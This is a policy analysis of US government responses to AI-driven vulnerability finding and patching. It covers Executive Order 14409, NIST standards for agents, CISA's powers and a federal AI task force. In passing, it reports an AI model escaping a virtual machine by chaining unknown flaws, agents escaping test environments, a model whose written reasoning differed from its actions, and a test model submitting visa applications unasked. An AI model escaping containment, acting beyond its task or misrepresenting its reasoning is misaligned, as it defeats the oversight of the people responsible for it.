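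NIST would need a comparison group, since patching times change from year to year even without AI. It could give the AI tools first to a randomly chosen half of the participating organizations, then compare the two halves after six months. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that the organizers of future contests enter a simple system of their own, to show how much the advanced ones add.

The senators refer to "participating" federal systems and infrastructure, which suggests that organizations would volunteer. Volunteers are likely to have more staff and newer equipment than the organizations that most need help. NIST should therefore publish separate results for small hospitals, small utilities and similar groups, or pay some of them to take part.

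### Objections and replies

The most immediate objection is that maintainers, including PHP's, already have more reports than they can handle. Some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

Supporters reply that AI can do more of the maintainers' work. Google has connected its automatic fuzzing service for open-source projects to CodeMender, an AI agent that looks for the cause of a flaw and writes a patch, so that maintainers receive a fix along with the report. Patch the Planet's results suggest that this approach helps. But maintainers must still take responsibility for any patch they accept, and 207 of the programme's patches were awaiting their decision in early November. The objection is much weaker against a programme that limits reports to what each project can handle and pays people to review them.

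AI-written patches may also break things, as reviewers of the contest patches found. Better checks would catch some of these mistakes. The more accurate systems in the contest tested patches against several proofs of the same flaw, fuzzed the patched program again or asked a model to criticize the patch. Trail of Bits now publishes a tool for finding what else an agent's patch has changed. Installing patches in stages limits the harm from mistakes the checks miss. People write faulty patches too, so AI error rates should be compared with human ones, which the contest did not measure. Until someone measures them, a person should approve any AI-written patch to a system that people's lives depend on.

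Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, warned in Cybersecurity Dive that attackers can use the same tools. DARPA's finalists published their tools for anyone to download.

One response is to restrict the strongest models. In October Anthropic divided its programme for security professionals into three levels of access, and those who qualify get strong models with fewer automatic blocks on hacking requests. This gives defenders a head start, but Anthropic expected in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos, and criminals already use freely available ones. Defenders have a more lasting advantage because they can check code before they release it. Of the 22 planted flaws that the contest systems found and fuzzing missed, 15 were in recent changes to a program. Catching a flaw before release avoids the need to issue a patch,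 keep the flaw secret or take a server offline.

The tools can be dangerous even without an attacker. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine of the kind people use to contain agents. It escaped three times, the third time by finding and combining three previously unknown flaws. This makes the senators' request for secure test environments more urgent, because an ordinary virtual machine might not contain the agents that a grand challenge would use.

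Results from the contest may not carry over to old systems in hospitals and utilities. The AI systems in the contest had each program's source code, instructions for building it and ready-made ways of testing it. The maker of an infusion pump may supply only the pump's firmware (its built-in software) as binary machine code, which is much harder for AI to analyse than source code. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to analyse the firmware of medical devices. Some equipment cannot be patched even if AI finds a flaw in it.

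Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure when Nighswander spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others could not get permission.

Supporters can point to the Trail of Bits project, run with the Department of Health and Human Services, which has fixed many flaws in medical devices. They also argue that old devices contain open-source components, so fixing a component eventually helps everyone who uses it. But the fix helps only if the manufacturer puts it into an update and the hospital installs it, so the 491 days still apply. For equipment like this, the grand challenge should probably first test temporary blocks and ways to isolate a vulnerable device from the rest of the network.

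## What NIST, CISA and the task force can do, and how the government has responded

Much of what Cantwell and Rounds ask for was already federal policy on paper. On 2 June 2026, more than five months before their letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing agencies to speed up the defence of government networks, get better security tools to small hospitals and utilities, and set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The senators write that "a coordinated national strategy" is missing and do not mention the order. They still have a point, because the order relies on voluntary cooperation, adds no money and sets no measure of success.

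### Executive Order 14409

The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), overlaps with several of the senators' requests but omits two of the most important:

| The senators' request | Trump's instruction in June | Agency in charge | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get defensive tools to hospitals, banks and utilities | Make security tools, including some advanced AI models, easier for them to obtain | CISA | 2 July |
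| Find and fix flaws in widely used software | Form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities | Treasury | 2 July |
| Secure federal systems | Give their defence priority | CISA, the Defense Department and the Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
| Specify the resources needed | Look for existing grant money, and hire more cybersecurity specialists | The White House budget office and the federal personnel office | 2 July and 1 August |
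| Set security standards for defensive AI agents | None | None | None |
| Launch a grand challenge | None | None | None |

The clearinghouse could do the most for overloaded maintainers like PHP's. Its staff would coordinate who scans which software, check that reported flaws are real, decide which ones need fixing first and help distribute the patches. Cantwell and Rounds have no plan of their own for sorting vulnerability reports, so the task force could build on this one. But the Treasury leads the clearinghouse, working with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, and the senators don't include the Treasury or the NSA among the agencies they want to bring together. Trump also invited AI companies and infrastructure operators to take part, but he didn't mention open-source maintainers, who have to approve many of the patches.

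Trump also asked the budget office to find grant money for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities, although maintainers had patched only an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* points out that the order offers no help for NIST's struggling National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity to published flaws. Many organizations rely on those details to decide what to patch first, and the number of published flaws is growing fast.

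Trump did not require the agencies to report publicly on any of these tasks, so outsiders cannot easily tell which they have finished. One visible result that fits his instructions is CISA's June order, which gives civilian agencies three days to patch the most dangerous flaws.

#### "Covered frontier models"

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". This is clearest in the part about the most capable models, where Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and related work. The agencies would also set a threshold, and the director of the NSA would decide which models exceeded it and were therefore "covered frontier models".

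Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to its first outside partners on 1 March. During development, it can ask the government whether the model is covered. If the NSA's director decides it is, the developer can give officials access as early as 30 January, 30 days before the partners. The developer and the government can also choose together which partners get the model early, such as a bank or a power company that wants to search its own software for flaws.

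The process is voluntary. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, so the developer could skip the process and release its model on 1 March. The process also does not address models that are already freely available, including the Chinese ones that ARTEX users mostly chose for their attacks.

The secrecy is partly justified, since a public ranking of models by hacking ability would help attackers choose which one to use. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

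Johnson reported in October that the administration had reached an agreement on safety testing with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but had not published it. Federal testing had so far measured what models could do without restricting them.

#### The June restrictions on Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that the government could also force a company to restrict its models. Five Democratic senators describe the episode in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). On 12 June the department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide.

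The department cited an undisclosed national security concern. Officials later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls completely on 30 June. The five senators accept that the government may have had real security concerns but object to secret standards and case-by-case decisions.

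Anyone who used these models to find or fix software flaws also lost access to them, in most cases for at least two weeks. If hospitals and utilities come to depend on defensive AI, a sudden restriction on a model could leave them without protection. Cantwell and Rounds do not discuss this risk, and their plan would need a way to keep defensive tools running while officials investigate the model behind them.

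### NIST and its AI centre

The senators' plan would give NIST most of the technical work, much of which it has the right experience to do. NIST's main catalogue of security controls already covers who may use a system and how to monitor and audit it. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, with separate guidance for single agents and for groups of agents working together. Its AI centre asked the public in January 2026 for evidence on how to secure agents. The senators' request for agent standards would expand work that NIST had already begun.

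Some of those standards would be much easier to write than others:

- **Access limits.** The usual rule is to give a program only the permissions it needs. An agent that writes patches might be able to change a test copy of a hospital's records system but not the live one.
- **Audits.** An auditor can check whether an organization keeps complete records of what its agents do and whether somebody reviews them.
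- **Monitoring.** Agents work too fast for people to watch every step. In testimony that Johnson quotes, Chris Painter of METR told Congress that other AI systems now do much of the monitoring. NIST would have to find out how often one model misses another's misconduct.
- **Test environments.** A standard that simply required a virtual machine would be too weak, given GPT-5.6-Cyber's escapes from one.

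The senators also want agents whose behaviour people can explain. This is the hardest request, because a model's written reasoning can differ from what it does, as it did in Cohere's test. NIST could more realistically require a complete record of an agent's actions than a reliable explanation of them.

Companies normally follow NIST's standards by choice, but the government can make them binding in some areas without a new law on AI. Federal agencies already have to meet many of NIST's security standards. The Defense Department requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST standard, and it could write rules for AI agents into contracts in the same way. This would reach the defence supply chains that the senators want to protect first, but it would do little for a rural hospital, which may have no federal contracts of this kind.

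#### Whether the AI centre can publish

In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in NIST's AI centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, then wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test results for advanced models. He asked them to let the centre keep working alongside the NSA and publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

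Budd was particularly concerned about losing public evaluations of Chinese models. The centre had published tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, including research on serious security weaknesses. He argued that these findings help developers and businesses avoid unsafe models.

The centre, a federal laboratory with no models to sell, could run the same tasks as the Qwen test in the senators' letter on Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Cohere's own models to settle whether Qwen is unusual. If it had to keep the results secret, they would not help companies choose a model.

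The grand challenge also depends on published results. The senators want NIST to devise "independent methods to measure performance and security". Hospitals and utilities need to see those results, including how often patches fail, before they trust an AI tool with their systems.

### What CISA can command

Federal authority over computer networks depends on who owns them:

| Networks | What the government can do |
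|---|---|
| Civilian federal agencies | CISA can issue binding directives, including deadlines for patching |
| The Defense Department | The Defense Secretary gives the orders |
| National security systems, which include classified intelligence and military networks | The Committee on National Security Systems sets security policy |
| State and local governments | CISA can offer tools, warnings and advice |
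| Private hospitals, banks and utilities | CISA can offer the same help, while binding rules mostly come from the regulators of each industry |

CISA could therefore fairly directly carry out the senators' request to secure civilian federal websites. For critical infrastructure, the senators ask it only to "help accelerate" the adoption of defensive AI, which matches its more limited powers there. If CISA finds the same dangerous flaw on servers at the Department of Agriculture and a county hospital, it can order the department to install the patch within three days, but it can only warn the hospital, whose server stays exposed if nobody there reads the warning.

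CISA has ways to reach organizations like the hospital. It offers free scans of systems connected to the internet. If it finds a vulnerable infrastructure system but cannot tell who owns it, it can demand the owner's identity from the internet provider, then warn the owner. Trump's June order also lets it offer security tools to "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", which can include covered frontier models where appropriate.

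Access to a powerful model would not help small organizations much by itself, because somebody has to run the model, check its patches and restart the machines. CISA would probably protect more of them by working through the companies that already manage their computers. One company managing computers for 200 small hospitals could test a patch once for each common system and install it for all of them. The attack on ConnectWise shows the danger of this approach, since an intruder in such a company may be able to reach all its customers. CISA would need to help secure these companies first.

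Staffing is another constraint. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025, and cuts to other federal technology jobs left agencies with fewer people to carry out its directives. Trump's order calls for more cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force. According to heise, nearly 30 AI companies lend the government about 1,000 employees for two years each under this programme. They have useful skills, but the government would spread them across many departments. Some could also advise agencies on whether to buy their own employers' products. Independent testing by NIST would help to control this conflict of interest.

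### What the task force can do by itself

The task force appears to have authority mostly to coordinate. Trump's announcement, as quoted by ABC News, makes it responsible for "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government". The day after, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) observed that he had not said what powers it would have. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reports that he did say it would reach out to infrastructure providers, AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. The task force could therefore hold the meeting the senators want without new authority.

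The task force's members have considerable powers in their own jobs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's department leads the vulnerability clearinghouse. Scott Kupor runs the personnel office that has to hire the cybersecurity specialists, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, could test defensive AI on military systems. If these officials agreed on a plan, they could carry out much of it themselves. But Riley's list of members does not include the heads of Homeland Security and Commerce, the departments that contain CISA and NIST. Clayton would have to get their cooperation or ask the White House to direct them.

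The task force is unlikely to propose strict new rules. Its charter requires it to prevent "overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. Riley adds that the members are to recommend how agencies can respond better with their existing powers. Cantwell and Rounds want a plan that also specifies the "authorities needed", which may include powers that no agency has. The two senators may have to work out those additional powers in Congress.

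#### The 120-day deadline

Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that the task force would report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The part of Trump's announcement that ABC News quotes gives no deadline. Gold reports that the task force started the 120 days when it adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make the report due on 12 February 2027. Counted from the announcement on 4 October, the deadline would be 1 February.

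The senators wrote 33 days after the charter was adopted, early enough to influence the result. The task force had already asked the President's science advisers to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, so its February report is the most likely place for an official answer to the letter. The senators want agencies to receive specific tasks and milestones, so even an accurate report on the risks would fall short if it did not assign work such as installing patches.

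### The response up to early December

Clayton had not commented on the letter by 18 November, according to Greig and Smalley. A limited news search on 6 December 2026 found no public reply from him, the White House, NIST or CISA. Officials may have replied privately, and 19 days is a short time to produce a national plan.

Clayton agrees with part of the letter. In the days around its publication, he spoke publicly about the need to use AI to find and patch vulnerabilities. He has not said whether he supports a grand challenge, standards for defensive agents or a target for patching times.

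The task force's known work is mostly about AI developers. In October, according to Stan, its four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, weak fixes or a refusal to take responsibility. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Michael's planned early-warning system could help CISA alert possible victims sooner, but it would not shorten the time a hospital needs to install a patch. It is also unclear what the task force could do to a company that ignored its leaders' warning, because the companies' September accord is only "morally binding", in Trump's words.

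The main new proposal in Congress on these issues is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published in outline in November. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that the act would require AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, disclose how they use AI in their own research and development, and work with the government and outside researchers. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

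As Johnson describes it, the outline includes more from Cantwell and Rounds's October letter than from their November one. It does not include a grand challenge or help for small organizations that cannot patch quickly. The annual defence bill would be a more natural place for those ideas, since Rounds sits on the committee that writes the Senate's version and the senators want to include defence contractors.

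### Binding rules or voluntary cooperation

The administration prefers voluntary cooperation. When Trump announced the companies' accord in September, Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). For cyber defence, cooperation lets agencies start immediately, and companies may share sensitive findings more freely if they do not fear a penalty. It also avoids the need for a legal definition of "AI agent", which could be outdated within three years.

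Some Republicans want the government to be more active, though not necessarily to regulate. In September Todd Young of Indiana asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio for formal talks between the National Security Council, AI developers and cybersecurity experts. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that Young was worried about AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electricity grids. Cantwell and Rounds want a similar meeting, but with many more agencies, and they expect it to produce a plan.

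Supporters of binding rules argued for them at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, said Congress should make companies test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents and give independent evaluators access. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat from Florida, argued that companies that can build such models must also secure the systems that run them. At present, a company can decline a test, or choose an evaluator and restrict what that evaluator publishes.

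Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, replied that a regulation could take two or three years to develop, by which time the technology would look entirely different. This is a good objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to a simple requirement to let outsiders test a model before release, because the law could let NIST choose the tests and update them every few months.

Burlison also wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress wrote new ones. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another non-profit, agreed that the government should use the laws it has, and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could act against deceptive practices. He said companies could still be held responsible, because people had designed the test environments and supervised the runs from which AI agents escaped, and the law could require those people to take reasonable care.

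The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, but in many of the recent incidents nobody had asked the AI agent to break in, so prosecutors would have trouble showing that anyone at the company intended it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable. Intent is much easier to prove when criminals aim a tool such as ARTEX at a bank, and in his June order Trump told the Attorney General to give priority to such cases.

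Neither side's proposals at the hearing, as Johnson reports them, would do much about slow patching. Testing American models before release might keep a dangerous one from attackers for a while, but it would not fix old flaws in a hospital's computers or stop people from using Chinese models. A rule to speed up patching would set deadlines for infrastructure operators, as CISA does for federal agencies. It would also need funding, because a hospital with no security staff cannot meet a three-day deadline.

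### An intelligence chief in charge of civilian defence

Clayton's main job is intelligence, but most of the senators' plan concerns civilian computers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, writes that his new role puts him in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and economic policy. This differs greatly from the intelligence post he described in July, when the Senate was considering his nomination. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton*, he called the director "the President's principal intelligence advisor", whose role is to give officials and Congress accurate and objective intelligence. The committee's AI questions mostly concerned foreign adversaries.

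His office also has little experience of defending hospitals or small businesses. In March, when Clayton's predecessor Tulsi Gabbard led it, CyberScoop described the office's cybersecurity work as modernizing the intelligence agencies' own systems, while CISA searched for intruders on civilian federal networks.

A more serious doubt is that intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can use them to spy. A maintainer who reports a flaw to a federal programme may therefore wonder whether officials will want it fixed. heise predicts that under the June order the NSA and others will find vulnerabilities and decide whether and when they get fixed. The order does not go that far, since it puts the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and makes cooperation with industry voluntary. But it does give the NSA a role, and it does not require the clearinghouse to pass every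 flaw to the people who can fix it.

There are also good reasons to have Clayton lead. He can see classified information about foreign hackers, and he reports to the President, which should help when departments disagree. He previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and told the Senate committee that he had worked with "controls, cybersecurity, and audit systems" in government and business.

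Clayton could answer most of these doubts by leaving the daily work to civilian agencies. He would bring the departments together and share threat intelligence, while CISA handled the vulnerability reports and NIST measured the results. A public commitment to send every reported flaw promptly to the software's maintainers would also help, because the programme cannot work unless the people who write the patches trust it.
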